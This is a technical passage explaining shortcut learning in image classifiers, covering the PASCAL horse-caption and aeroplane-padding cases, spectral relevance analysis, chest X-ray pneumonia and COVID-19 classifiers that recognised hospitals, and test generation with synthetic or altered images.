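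The other classifier uses Fisher vectors and has no layers of learned filters. It describes the edges in small patches of a grey version of the photograph, compares them with 256 typical patterns, and summarises the comparison in a long list of numbers, the Fisher vector. It does this for the whole image and again for seven parts of it. A linear formula for each class then turns the numbers into a score. The researchers took a CNN already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on photographs from PASCAL, a much smaller collection. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) can produce heatmaps for both classifiers.

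| | Fisher-vector classifier | CNN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Horse: average precision | 80.45% | 81.60% |
| Horse: what the heatmaps mark | The caption, where there is one; hurdles in some others | Horse and rider |
| Aeroplane: average precision | 79.08% | 88.08% |
| Aeroplane: what the heatmaps mark | The aircraft and the plain sky in the upper half | Mostly the aircraft, but in some images the artificial border |

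Average precision measures how consistently a model scores photographs of the class above all others, with 100% for a perfect ranking. The two models' scores on horses differ by about one point, so nobody could have told from the scores that the models worked so differently. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) reports a similar case in which two accurate classifiers on a task about glasses relied on different features, including different spurious ones.

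To confirm the suspicion, the researchers edited the caption out of a horse photograph. The Fisher-vector classifier then failed to recognise the horse, while the CNN's score hardly changed. When they pasted the caption onto a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher-vector classifier changed its answer to "horse". These tests used individual pictures, but Lapuschkin and colleagues also divided the horse photographs in the test set by whether they had a caption. The Fisher-vector classifier recognised a considerably larger share of the captioned photographs than of the uncaptioned ones, while the caption made little difference to the CNN.

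The division on its own would be weaker evidence than the edited pictures, because the captioned photographs all came from one horse-themed website and might have been easier for some other reason. Such a comparison can mislead, as the results for show-jumping hurdles show. Both models did better on photographs with hurdles, but the heatmaps marked the hurdles only for the Fisher-vector classifier. For the CNN, they marked the jumping horse and the rider's knees, so it probably did better only because the photographs with hurdles showed the horse clearly from the front.

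Lapuschkin and colleagues offer two main reasons why only one model learned the caption. The Fisher-vector classifier describes parts of the image separately, so it can easily use a pattern that always appears in the same corner. The CNN had already learned about animals from ImageNet, whose classes include zebras and sorrel horses. But their comparison does not isolate these causes, because they trained the Fisher-vector classifier on the 2007 edition of PASCAL VOC and the CNN on the 2012 edition, where the caption may have been more or less common. CNNs can probably learn to rely on such text too. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), which develops heatmaps for networks with uncertain weights, reports strong relevance on the watermark in a PASCAL horse photograph.

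### Why the test set hid the caption

About a fifth of the horse photographs in both the training set and the test set carried the caption. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test set has 100 horse photographs and 20 of them have captions. A classifier recognises 19 of those 20 and 61 of the other 80, so it scores 80%. If someone removed the captions, it might recognise only 9 of the 20, and its score would drop to 70%. A developer who has only the original photographs would see the 80% score.

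Testing also could not reveal the opposite error, calling a captioned picture of something else a horse, because only the horse pictures in the test set had captions. More photographs from the same sources would not have helped, because they would still have included no captioned cars. According to Lapuschkin and colleagues, researchers used the collection as a benchmark for almost a decade without noticing the captions. A person checking whether a photograph shows a horse has no reason to read a small caption in the corner.

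### Spectral relevance analysis

Heatmaps can reveal a fault of this kind, but somebody has to look at them, and a collection of this size produces thousands. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), the method that Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced, sorts the heatmaps so that a person needs to inspect only a few groups. For one class, it works as follows:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap of the class score for every image of the class.
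2. Shrink the heatmaps to a common size, here 20 by 20 cells, by adding up the relevance in each cell, and normalise them.
3. Link each heatmap to the few others that resemble it most. The links form a similarity graph.
4. Estimate from the graph how many separate groups there are.
5. Assign each heatmap to a group with a standard clustering algorithm.
6. Have a person look at the unusual groups and judge whether the marked feature is a proper reason for the answer.

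The estimate in step 4 uses a matrix called the graph Laplacian, $L = D - W$. The entry $W_{ij}$ is 1 if heatmaps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise, and $D$ holds each heatmap's number of links on its diagonal. If we give every heatmap a number $x_i$, then

$$x^\top L\,x = \sum_{\text{links } (i,j)} (x_i - x_j)^2$$

The sum is zero only when linked heatmaps have equal numbers. If the graph consists of two unconnected groups, each group can have its own number and the sum is still zero. As a result, $L$ has exactly as many zero eigenvalues as the graph has unconnected groups. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches certain special vectors, its eigenvectors.)

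If six heatmaps form two groups of three, with every pair inside a group linked, the eigenvalues of $L$ are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. The two zeros indicate two groups. Real groups are rarely so cleanly separated. If one link joins the two groups, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Only one is exactly zero, but the jump after the second value, called the *eigengap*, still indicates two groups. The eigenvector for 0.44 has positive numbers for one group and negative numbers for the other, and the clustering algorithm uses this difference to separate them. Lapuschkin and colleagues use a normalised version of $L$ so that they can compare classes of different sizes.

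For the Fisher-vector classifier's horse heatmaps, the gaps pointed to four groups. One contained horses with riders, and another contained hurdles and similar surroundings. The other two contained captions, one in upright photographs and the other in landscape ones. The caption probably formed two groups because it falls on different grid cells in photographs of different shapes. SpRAy compares where the relevance lies, so a person has to notice that two groups have the same cause.

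The CNN's horse heatmaps formed a single group. The horse photographs also formed a single group when the researchers clustered them, so sorting the photographs by appearance would not have revealed the caption. But the researchers already knew about the caption from the 2015 work, and the horse result therefore mainly shows that SpRAy can find a known fault.

### The aeroplane borders

The aeroplane result is better evidence, because nobody had known of the fault. The CNN accepts only square images, so the researchers scaled each photograph's longer side to 256 pixels and filled the missing strips by repeating the pixels at the edge. For an aeroplane against a clear sky, this adds smooth blue bands above and below. SpRAy separated out a small group of aeroplane heatmaps in which these bands had high relevance. An earlier manual inspection of heatmaps from all 20 classes had missed this.

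An average would also have missed the bands. Bach and colleagues had measured how much each model depends on an object's surroundings by dividing the average positive relevance per pixel outside the object's box by the average inside it. For the CNN, aeroplanes were among the classes with the lowest ratio. Lapuschkin and colleagues take this as a sign that the CNN does not depend mainly on the bands to recognise aeroplanes, although the effect is consistent.

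They then compared the original padding with five alternatives: mirroring the image, cropping it to a square, and filling the strips with sky blue, a random colour or random noise. On aeroplane photographs, all five lowered the average aeroplane score. Sky blue lowered it less than cropping did, a random colour lowered it more, and noise lowered it most.

The drop with noise is hard to interpret, since noise can disrupt a network's output wherever it appears, as the noise-filled boxes did in the pedestrian experiment. The photographs without aeroplanes give clearer evidence, because sky-blue padding raised their aeroplane score. Plain padding also had a larger effect on the roughly 3,800 landscape photographs, which are padded above and below, than on the roughly 900 upright ones, which are padded at the sides. This is consistent with the network having learned to associate aeroplanes with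 plain sky at the top and bottom of the picture.

The researchers warn that the CNN might report many non-existent aeroplanes if someone pointed a camera at the sky. This is plausible, but the padding tests measured average changes in the score, not how often the CNN would classify an empty sky as an aeroplane.

### From 20 classes to 1,000

Reading the eigenvalues by eye is feasible for 20 classes, but the usual ImageNet benchmark has 1,000. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) replaced this step with a score. They clustered each class's heatmaps in several ways and measured how compact the clusters were and how far apart they lay. They then ranked the classes by average score for inspection, highest first.

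They applied this to VGG-16, a widely used CNN, and found many candidates:

- A watermark in the corner of garbage truck photographs, and Chinese characters across the middle of pictures of cartons.
- A grey border around mountain bikes.
- Laptop lids that someone had rendered digitally from one fixed angle, with different patterns printed on them.
- Mannequin heads in pictures of stoles, which are a kind of shawl.
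- Bare male torsos in pictures of swimming trunks.

To check the ranking, they looked for artefacts by eye in the 20 highest-scoring classes, the 20 lowest-scoring classes and 63 random ones. Within the top 20, a higher score was a good sign of an artefact. Among the random classes, the ranking was hardly better than guessing, and some of the lowest-scoring classes also had artefacts. The ranking is therefore useful for deciding which classes to inspect first, but a low score doesn't mean a class is free of artefacts.

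An experiment with handwritten digits gives a better idea of what the method misses, because the researchers planted the fault themselves. They trained a network for each digit from 0 to 9, using images in which a fifth of the examples of that digit had a distinctive colour. The heatmaps split into clear groups for six of the ten digits. The networks for 2 and 4 had barely learned the colour, so there was little to find. But the network for 8 often misclassified other coloured digits as 8, and SpRAy did not reveal this.

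Searches on this scale have continued with newer kinds of model. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) looked for spurious correlations across the ImageNet validation set. Unlike CNNs, vision transformers divide an image into patches, in this case 196, and process them together. In a surprisingly large number of images, the box around the labelled object covered more than 160 patches, so the paper analysed those images separately. Checks that treat relevance outside the box as suspicious may also miss a caption or border in these images, because it may lie inside the box.

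### Removing a fault after finding it

One remedy is to delete the affected photographs and retrain, but this also discards good pictures of horses or cartons. Anders and colleagues tried two alternatives. In the first, they added the artefact to images of all classes and continued training. A watermark that appears in every class no longer helps to recognise garbage trucks, so the network is less likely to use it.

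They tested this on 100 ImageNet classes by pasting an artefact onto every validation image and comparing the treated network with an untreated one given the same extra training without the artefact. The treated network did clearly better with the Chinese characters found on cartons and slightly better with mannequin heads. With the cutting pattern of a jigsaw puzzle, its accuracy stayed at about 50%, while the untreated network's collapsed.

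There was almost no benefit for the garbage truck watermark, because pasting it onto other images had barely affected either network, even though the heatmaps had marked it strongly. The watermark may have supported the answer only when a truck was also present, or it may have mattered less than the heatmaps suggested.

The second method needs no further training. The researchers look for a direction $v$ in the network's activations, a vector of length 1, that separates images with the artefact from images without it. They then insert a step that replaces the activations $a$ of every image with

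$$a' = a - \big(v^\top (a - z)\big)\,v$$

where $z$ is the average for images without the artefact. Suppose there are only two activations and the artefact affects the second, so $v = (0, 1)$. If $a = (3, 5)$ and $z = (2, 1)$, the result is $(3, 1)$. The first activation stays as it was and the second goes back to its normal value.

In one test the researchers added the mannequin-head direction to the activations of images from all 100 classes. On a scale where each image's largest score is 1, the average score of the correct class fell from 0.91 to 0.48, while the score for "stole" rose from 0.11 to 0.53. With the correction in place, the correct class scored 0.87 and "stole" scored 0.11. However, the correction removes the same direction that the test added, so the scores would have recovered even if that direction had little to do with mannequins.

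Anders and colleagues therefore also used heatmaps to check whether the direction matched the intended artefact. It did for mannequin heads at a late layer. For the rounded corners on some stole pictures, the correction worked at an earlier layer, reducing the relevance of the corners. At the late layer, it mainly reduced the relevance of the stole and increased that of the corners. All these pictures showed the same person in the same blue stole, so the corners could not be separated from the stole using these examples.

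The ordinary test set is of little use for judging a repair because its images contain the same artefacts, so a network that stops using them may score lower than before. A developer who picks the most accurate version could therefore restore the fault. Work on removing such faults continues, for example in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), but developers still need images without the artefact, or with it in the wrong place, to measure whether a repair has worked.

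### What the search can miss

SpRAy works best when the feature a classifier wrongly relies on occupies its own region of the image, as a caption or border does. A heatmap does not separate colour from shape, so reliance on the colour of a horse's coat would not stand out. Many heatmaps also hide colour by adding up the relevance of the red, green and blue values at each pixel, so Anders and colleagues had to keep the three separate in the digit experiment. A caption that changed position between images would also be harder to find, because its heatmaps would be less alike. Anders and colleagues reduced this problem by clustering relevance at layers inside the network, where a feature's position matters less. The torsos in the swimming trunks pictures stood out at these layers but not at the pixel level.

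To be found by SpRAy, a fault must also affect only some images of a class. If every horse photograph had carried the same caption in the same corner, the heatmaps might have formed one group with no gap. SpRAy needs an existing collection of images, whereas *UNBOX* (2026) generates images that a classifier labels with high confidence and gathers words that describe them. For the class "baseball player", general features of outdoor sport outweighed anything specific to baseball.

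Finally, a person has to recognise the fault. In the swimming trunks class, the two groups that stood out most were good pictures of swimming trunks, and the torsos came third out of 32. No agreed measure could replace this judgement. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) calls measuring spurious correlations in natural images an open problem.

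A copyright caption is clearly not part of a horse, but it is harder to decide whether a classifier should use water to recognise boats. The Fisher-vector classifier recognised boats mainly by the water beneath them and reached an average precision of 70.88%, against 77.20% for the CNN. The researchers gave it a picture of a shipwreck on land, which it classified as an aeroplane. Its reliance on water might be acceptable for sorting holiday photographs, but not for finding boats in a dry dock.

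## Chest X-ray classifiers that recognised the hospital

The caption on the horse photographs helped a classifier because it identified their source website. An X-ray can also show which hospital it came from, for example through the style of the letter that marks the patient's left or right side. If one hospital treats far more pneumonia patients than another, a CNN can appear good at detecting pneumonia when it is partly recognising the hospital. Researchers call this reliance on spurious features instead of signs of disease shortcut learning. As with the captions, an ordinary test set from the same sources does not reveal it.

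### Pneumonia detection in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested CNNs on X-rays from hospitals that had supplied none of the training images. Their dataset contained 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems.

| Hospital system | X-rays | Share with pneumonia |
| --- | --- | --- |
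| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 1.0% |

Mount Sinai's rate is so high partly because most of its images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, whereas Indiana's all showed outpatients. The labels also differ. Software derived Mount Sinai's from radiologists' reports and counted an X-ray as positive even if the report mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

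Zech and colleagues started with a DenseNet-121 already trained on ImageNet. This common CNN design has about seven million adjustable values. They trained one copy on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept the Indiana images for testing. They scored each classifier by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), the same kind of score as FACER's. The AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it.

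| Training images | AUC, new patients from the training hospitals | AUC, the other large hospital | AUC, Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

Each single-hospital CNN did clearly worse at the other large hospital. Their smaller drops at Indiana could be due to chance, since Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia. The CNN trained on both hospitals fell from 0.931 internally to 0.815 at Indiana, a drop too large to attribute to chance. Combining the data made the internal score far too optimistic, but there is no sign that it made the CNN worse for patients at Indiana, where 0.815 was still the best result.

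The 0.931 is also odd because the same CNN reached only 0.733 at NIH and 0.805 at Mount Sinai when Zech and colleagues scored it on each training hospital separately. CNNs trained on a single hospital scored about the same.

### A good score without any sign of disease

A small invented example shows how the combined score can be so much higher. Hospitals A and B each have 100 X-rays, of which 36 from A and 4 from B show pneumonia. A classifier recognises only the hospital, so it gives every image from A a score of 0.36 and every image from B a score of 0.04.

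To compute the AUC, draw one of the 40 X-rays with pneumonia and one of the 160 without. The X-ray with pneumonia comes from A 90% of the time (36 of 40), and the one without comes from B 60% of the time (96 of 160). Both happen in 54% of draws, and the classifier then ranks the pair correctly. It gets the order wrong in 4% of draws, when the X-ray with pneumonia comes from B and the other from A. In the remaining 42%, both images come from the same hospital and have equal scores, which counts as half a success:

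$$\mathrm{AUC} = 0.54 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.42 = 0.75$$

This classifier matches the NIH-trained CNN's score at its own hospital without using any sign of disease. Within A or B alone, its AUC is 0.5 because it gives every X-ray there the same score.

Zech and colleagues ran the same check on their real data, ranking the combined test images only by their hospital's pneumonia rate. This gave an AUC of 0.861, higher than the CNN reached within either hospital. By a rough calculation from the published counts, about three quarters of the pairs of one positive and one negative image combine images from different hospitals, so a classifier that can tell the hospitals apart gets most of those pairs right.

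That does not prove that the CNN used the hospital to predict pneumonia. The researchers got better evidence from an experiment in which they controlled the pneumonia rates. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases that came from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, training hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
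| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The internal score rose as the difference between the rates grew, whichever rate was higher, but the score at Indiana did not. When the rates were equal, the two scores were nearly the same. The lower scores at Indiana suggest that the shortcut also made the CNN worse at detecting pneumonia, but this is less certain because it rests on only 39 cases.

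### How the hospital shows in the image

Zech and colleagues trained another CNN to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from. It was right for 99.95% of the NIH test images, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.59% of those from Indiana.

They then used a method closely related to Grad-CAM to make heatmaps of how much each of 49 image regions contributed to this CNN's decisions. The corners contributed especially strongly. In some images the heatmap highlighted a metal token that technicians place on the patient to show left or right, and which often looked different at different hospitals. But the CNN did not need the token. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 36 of the 49 regions were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. The token stands out in the published examples partly because the researchers subtracted each heatmap's average, which hid the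 weaker evidence across the rest of the image. They suspect that this evidence comes from differences in how hospitals take, process or compress their images.

These heatmaps explain the CNN that classified X-rays by hospital. They identify features that a pneumonia classifier could use, but they do not establish that one used the token. The experiment with controlled pneumonia rates is stronger evidence that the pneumonia CNNs used the hospital to make predictions, although it does not show which features they used to recognise it.

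Training and testing at a single hospital would not necessarily avoid the problem. A CNN could also distinguish portable scans taken on Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with inverted colours, so air looked white. The researchers noticed this only when they went through the images by hand.

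### COVID-19 classifiers and their two sources of images

In 2020, many research groups published CNNs that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays almost perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such classifiers to check what they had learned. Like the published groups, they took their COVID-19 images from one source and nearly all their other images from another. The COVID-19 images came from an online collection of 408 X-rays, many cropped from figures in scientific papers, and the others came mainly from the 112,120 NIH X-rays that Zech and colleagues had also used.

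This is an extreme version of the difference between Mount Sinai and NIH. No NIH image was positive, so a classifier could treat any consistent difference between the sources, even in how the images were cropped, as a sign of COVID-19.

The classifiers had an average AUC of 0.992 on new images from the same two sources, but only 0.76 on X-rays from the region of Valencia in Spain. DeGrave and colleagues describe this as losing half the performance, which is roughly right if we measure performance as the margin above 0.5, the AUC of random guessing. That margin fell from 0.492 to 0.26. They expected a smaller drop when they trained on the Spanish images, because the positive and negative X-rays came from the same region. But those classifiers had an AUC of 0.995 on new Spanish images and 0.70 on the American and online images. The Spanish data also combined two collections from different periods,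 and only one of them contained COVID-19 cases.

A classifier can score low on external data for reasons other than having learned to recognise the hospital. For instance, the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some patients with COVID-19 may have had no visible signs of it on their X-rays. DeGrave and colleagues therefore counted only patients whose X-rays a radiologist had marked as showing possible COVID-19, and the gap remained. It also remained with simpler networks, so the size of DenseNet-121 was probably not the cause.

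The classifiers had been rebuilt from published descriptions, so the originals might have behaved differently. But *Evaluation of multiple open source deep learning models* tested three released models on 129 X-rays and found AUCs between 0.666 and 0.778 for detecting COVID-19 pneumonia. One of them, COVID-Net, scored 0.735 on images from Philips machines and 0.598 on images from Agfa machines.

### What the heatmaps and generated images added

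DeGrave and colleagues made heatmaps with a gradient-based method called expected gradients. Some highlighted the lungs, as they should, but many highlighted the left or right markers, arrows drawn on the image, the image edges or the diaphragm. Radiologists do not usually look for COVID-19 at the edges or the diaphragm, but both can vary with how the patient stood and from which side the X-ray was taken.

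The researchers also used a CycleGAN, a pair of image-generating networks. One generator, $G$, turns a negative X-ray into one that resembles the positive images, and the other, $F$, does the reverse. During training, two further networks try to tell the generated images from real ones, which pushes the generators to make their output more convincing. Training also penalises

$$\lVert F(G(x)) - x \rVert_1$$

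the total pixel difference between an X-ray $x$ and the version that results from applying both generators in turn. This encourages the generators to keep the same patient's chest and to change only what separates the two groups.

The generators made the lungs more or less opaque, a reasonable change for COVID-19, but they also frequently added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the image borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered X-rays to the opposite class. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that the generators had altered most of the features the classifiers used. This somewhat overstates the result, because the generators changed lungs, markers and borders together, and any one of these changes might have been enough to change the classification. The CycleGAN learned from the two groups of images without using the classifiers, so its changes mainly show which shortcuts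 were available.

Editing one feature at a time gives clearer evidence. The researchers swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, and in another negative X-ray they moved the shoulders up to the top corners, where they tended to be in the positive images. The classifier's outputs, converted here to percentages, changed as follows:

| Edit | COVID-19 score before | COVID-19 score after |
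| --- | --- | --- |
| Negative X-ray receives the positive one's marker | about 0.0001% | about 50% |
| Positive X-ray receives the negative one's marker | 99.995% | 98.7% |
| Shoulders of a negative X-ray moved up | about 0.001% | 0.8% |

As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size as the marker. Going by the reported significance levels, only four of these raised the negative image's score by more than the marker did, and none lowered the positive image's score by more. The marker therefore mattered, but the positive X-ray stayed clearly positive without its own marker, so the classifier had other evidence, either in the lungs or in another shortcut. We also cannot tell from these individual examples how many X-rays in a hospital would get a different diagnosis.

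### Whether either method would have been enough

The external tests showed that the COVID-19 classifiers were much less reliable than their internal scores suggested, but they didn't show why. A developer who had only the two AUCs might have attributed the drop to the patients or the labels, or collected more images from the same sources, which would have left the problem in place. The heatmaps suggested specific features to check, and the edited X-rays confirmed two of them.

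Heatmaps alone would have been a weak warning. They marked the lungs in some images, and they could not have shown that the AUC would fall to 0.76. Janizek similarly says in a report by the Allen School (2021), the researchers' computer science department, that a classifier may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that problems become clear only across many. Viewers also have difficulty identifying evidence that is spread over most of the image, as in the hospital-recognising CNN, because no single region stands out.

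An external test can miss a shortcut that also works at the new hospital. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A CNN that recognises the tube could score well at every hospital that treats the condition this way, but it might miss patients who have no tube yet, who need the diagnosis most. DeGrave and colleagues found that CNNs could recognise a patient's sex almost as easily at a new hospital as at the old one. If more men than women had COVID-19 at both hospitals, a classifier could use sex to improve its external score. Some of the remaining 0.76 may therefore come from shortcuts.

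Even without either method, a developer who compared the internal results of Zech and colleagues' combined CNN would have had good reason to suspect that it used the hospital. Its AUC was 0.931 on both hospitals together, but 0.733 and 0.805 on each separately. This comparison was not possible for the NIH images in the COVID-19 study, because none of them was positive. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the researchers advise that each hospital should contribute both positive and negative images, which would make such a check possible.

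### More recent tests for shortcuts

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists documented cases of shortcut learning in chest X-rays, mammograms, photographs of the retina and brain scans, including some where the network used cues that people cannot readily see. Nobody seems to know what share of the classifiers in clinical use has this fault, because most of this research uses public image collections. DeGrave thought it safe to assume that the COVID-19 classifiers were rarely or never used clinically.

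One test for shortcuts is to remove the part of the image that a doctor would need. *Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) did this with chest X-rays and retinal photographs. All its CNNs trained on PadChest, one of the two Spanish collections in the COVID-19 study, still scored above chance with every method of masking the clinically relevant regions, so they must have used other information. That information need not all be spurious, because a mask that follows an organ's outline can reveal the organ's size, and some diseases affect more than one part of the chest.

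*RoentMod (2025)* edits real X-rays with an image generator to look for a different shortcut. Many classifiers learn to detect several diseases at once, and they may use signs of one disease as evidence for another that often occurs with it. The results suggest that current classifiers of this type may do so. A test at another hospital could easily miss this shortcut if the same diseases occur together there.

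Developers can also check the images before they train a classifier. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each look for one possible shortcut, such as image sharpness. If such a network can separate the COVID-19 images in a collection from the others, the shortcut is present. This test detected sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early open collection put together by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain shortcuts that nobody built a detector for.

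## Classifiers tested with generated and altered pictures

When the COVID-19 researchers edited X-rays, they already suspected that the side markers and shoulder position affected the classification. Testers can also search without a suspicion, by having a program produce many pictures that differ in a few controlled ways. *Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2017) does this for networks that detect cars. The program places a car on a picture of a road, so the car's position is known and nobody has to label the result.

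### A thousand pictures of one car

Each picture measures 1,242 by 375 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, or almost 1.4 million numbers in total. Most combinations of those numbers would look like coloured noise. Dreossi and colleagues instead describe each picture by three numbers between 0 and 1, for the car's horizontal position, its distance and the contrast. The possible values form a cube, called the *modification space*, in which every point corresponds to one picture. The point (0, 0, 0) gives a nearby car on the left with high contrast. At (1, 0, 0) the car is on the right, and at (1, 1, 1) it is on the right, far away and in low contrast. To make the distance look plausible, the program shrinks the car as it moves towards the vanishing point, where the sides of the road seem to meet.

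In each iteration of the test, the program picks a point, generates the picture, runs the network on it and stores the point with the network's output.

How it picks the points matters. A regular grid with ten values per dimension takes 1,000 pictures but covers only ten horizontal positions, so it could skip a narrow weak spot. Random points tend to form clumps and leave gaps. Dreossi and colleagues used a Halton sequence, which spreads points more evenly. For the first coordinate, it writes 1, 2, 3, 4 in binary and mirrors the digits behind the point, which gives 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8. The second coordinate does the same in base three and gives 1/3, 2/3, 1/9, 4/9. The quantity to keep small is the discrepancy of any box $J$ inside the cube,

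$$D(J) = \left|\frac{\text{points in } J}{\text{all points}} - \text{volume of } J\right|$$

A box that fills a quarter of the cube but holds only 10 of 100 points has a discrepancy of 0.15.

If pictures are hard to produce, the program can concentrate on likely failures instead. It fits a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to the scores so far. For any untried point $u$, the model predicts a score $\mu(u)$ with uncertainty $\sigma(u)$. The program next tries the point with the lowest $\mu(u) - \sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(u)$, where $\beta$ sets how much uncertainty counts. With $\sqrt{\beta} = 2$, a point with a predicted score of 0.7 and an uncertainty of 0.2 (result 0.3) comes before one with 0.6 and 0.05 (result 0.5), because the first could turn out much worse than predicted.

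Dreossi and colleagues published a comparison of SqueezeDet, a CNN designed for driving, and YOLO, a general-purpose detector. They used the Halton sequence to make 1,000 pictures of a Honda Civic on one country road. For each picture, they plotted the detector's confidence and the overlap between the predicted and true boxes at the car's position, then laid the plot over the road. SqueezeDet did well in general but had a blind spot for cars in the middle of the road on the right. YOLO's confidence and overlap fell with distance, and it had a blind area on the far left.

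A cluster of neighbouring failures is less likely to be a fluke than one failure among 1,000 pictures, but the way the program makes the pictures could still have caused it. The program only moves and shrinks the car, whereas a real car on the far left would also show the camera more of its side, so the odd view may partly explain YOLO's failures. Dreossi and colleagues limit their findings to this car and this background. *3DB*, a later tool by Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021), uses photorealistic simulation instead, and its developers report that their findings carried over to the physical world.

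### Searching for the worst picture

In 2021, a group at the University of Stuttgart tested classifiers with image alterations that should not affect the output. An engineer writes a rule, for example that a car remains a car whatever its colour and texture, and builds an image generator that can make only the changes the rule permits. A search then looks for the generated picture on which the network performs worst. The group takes a drastic change in the output as a sign of a "cognition gap", a wrong connection that the network has learned.

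The researchers tried the colour rule on AlexNet, the CNN that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, using one photograph of a car. AlexNet has no general class for cars, but its ten highest-scoring classes for the photograph were all vehicles or car parts. They marked the painted surfaces by hand and let the search change only the red values there, because unrestricted changes produced very unrealistic colours.

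The search repeats a method for making adversarial patterns, the fast gradient sign method. With "street sign" as the target, we can write one step as

$$x' = x - \varepsilon\, m \odot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, \text{street sign})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the picture and $J$ is the network's error if "street sign" were the correct answer. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ determines whether the program raises or lowers each value in the picture. The mask $m$ is 1 for the permitted red values and 0 elsewhere, $\odot$ is value-by-value multiplication, and $\varepsilon$ is the step size. After 15 steps, which took less than a second, AlexNet gave "street sign" a score of about 100%. None of the other nine leading classes was related to cars.

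The experiment doesn't support the group's conclusion that AlexNet relies heavily on the colour and texture of the paint and ignores the shape, lights and grille. The search adjusted every pixel separately, so the result was a pattern tailored to AlexNet, not a car in another colour. Such a pattern works because tiny effects add up. To use invented numbers, if a slight change to one pixel raises the street-sign score by 0.0005, similar changes to 20,000 pixels raise it by 10, which is easily enough to overturn a decision. Most CNNs are vulnerable to patterns of this kind, so the search might have succeeded just as well on the road or the sky around the car.

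Some simple controls would have helped. The researchers could have repainted the car in a hundred plain colours, added random red noise of the same strength, or run the same search on the background only. If AlexNet had recognised the car in every plain colour, that would have ruled out colour as the problem.

Their experiment also used only one kind of alteration. *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets*, a 2019 paper, searches through chains of ordinary changes, such as adjustments to brightness and contrast, for the chain that most reduces performance on a set of labelled images. Such a chain is better evidence of a general weakness because it has to reduce performance across many photographs and cannot be fitted to the pixels of one. But after several small changes, a person may no longer recognise what is in a picture. Darkening it by 30%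 five times, for example, leaves about 17% of its brightness. The paper therefore restricts the search to simple colour changes and limits the length of the chain.

### Altering a picture by hand

A search of this kind finds a picture that the classifier gets wrong but doesn't explain why. *VATUN* (Park, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives the engineer an interface for investigating the cause. The engineer picks an image that the classifier tends to confuse, alters it, for example by flipping it, and sees the prediction and Grad-CAM heatmap for both versions. Another view shows what would happen if the engineer altered the images of a whole class.

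If an engineer flips a picture of a ship upside down, the prediction might change to "airplane" and the heatmap might move from the hull to the strip of water now at the top. The engineer might then suspect that the classifier expects water at the bottom, and could test this by cropping the water out of the original. Three experts tried the system on an image classification task. A study this small can show whether people find the interface usable, but it can hardly show whether it uncovers weaknesses they would otherwise have missed.

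*Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness* (Sietzen, Lechner and colleagues, 2021) describes Perturber, a web application that uses a three-dimensional scene instead of a photograph. Users can change the camera, lighting, background, texture and other properties with more than 20 controls, and the predictions and the activations of selected neurons update immediately. When the texture was removed from a 3D model of a dog, a standard network classified it as a piggy bank, and the activations of two neurons that respond to dogs fell. A network that had also been trained on adversarial images still classified it as a dog, specifically a Siberian husky. Sietzen and colleagues then checked some of their users' observations on other images and networks, which is necessary because a single scene may be a special case.

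Whether "piggy bank" was a mistake is debatable. A smooth dog without fur looks rather like an ornament, and someone has to decide the right answer for such a picture.

### When the right answer changes too

Testers call this the oracle problem. An altered picture $x'$ reveals an error only if

$$\mathrm{oracle}(x') \neq f(x')$$

where $f(x')$ is the network's answer and the oracle gives the correct one. For a generated picture there is usually no such oracle, so most test generators start from a labelled image, change it a little and assume that the old label still applies.

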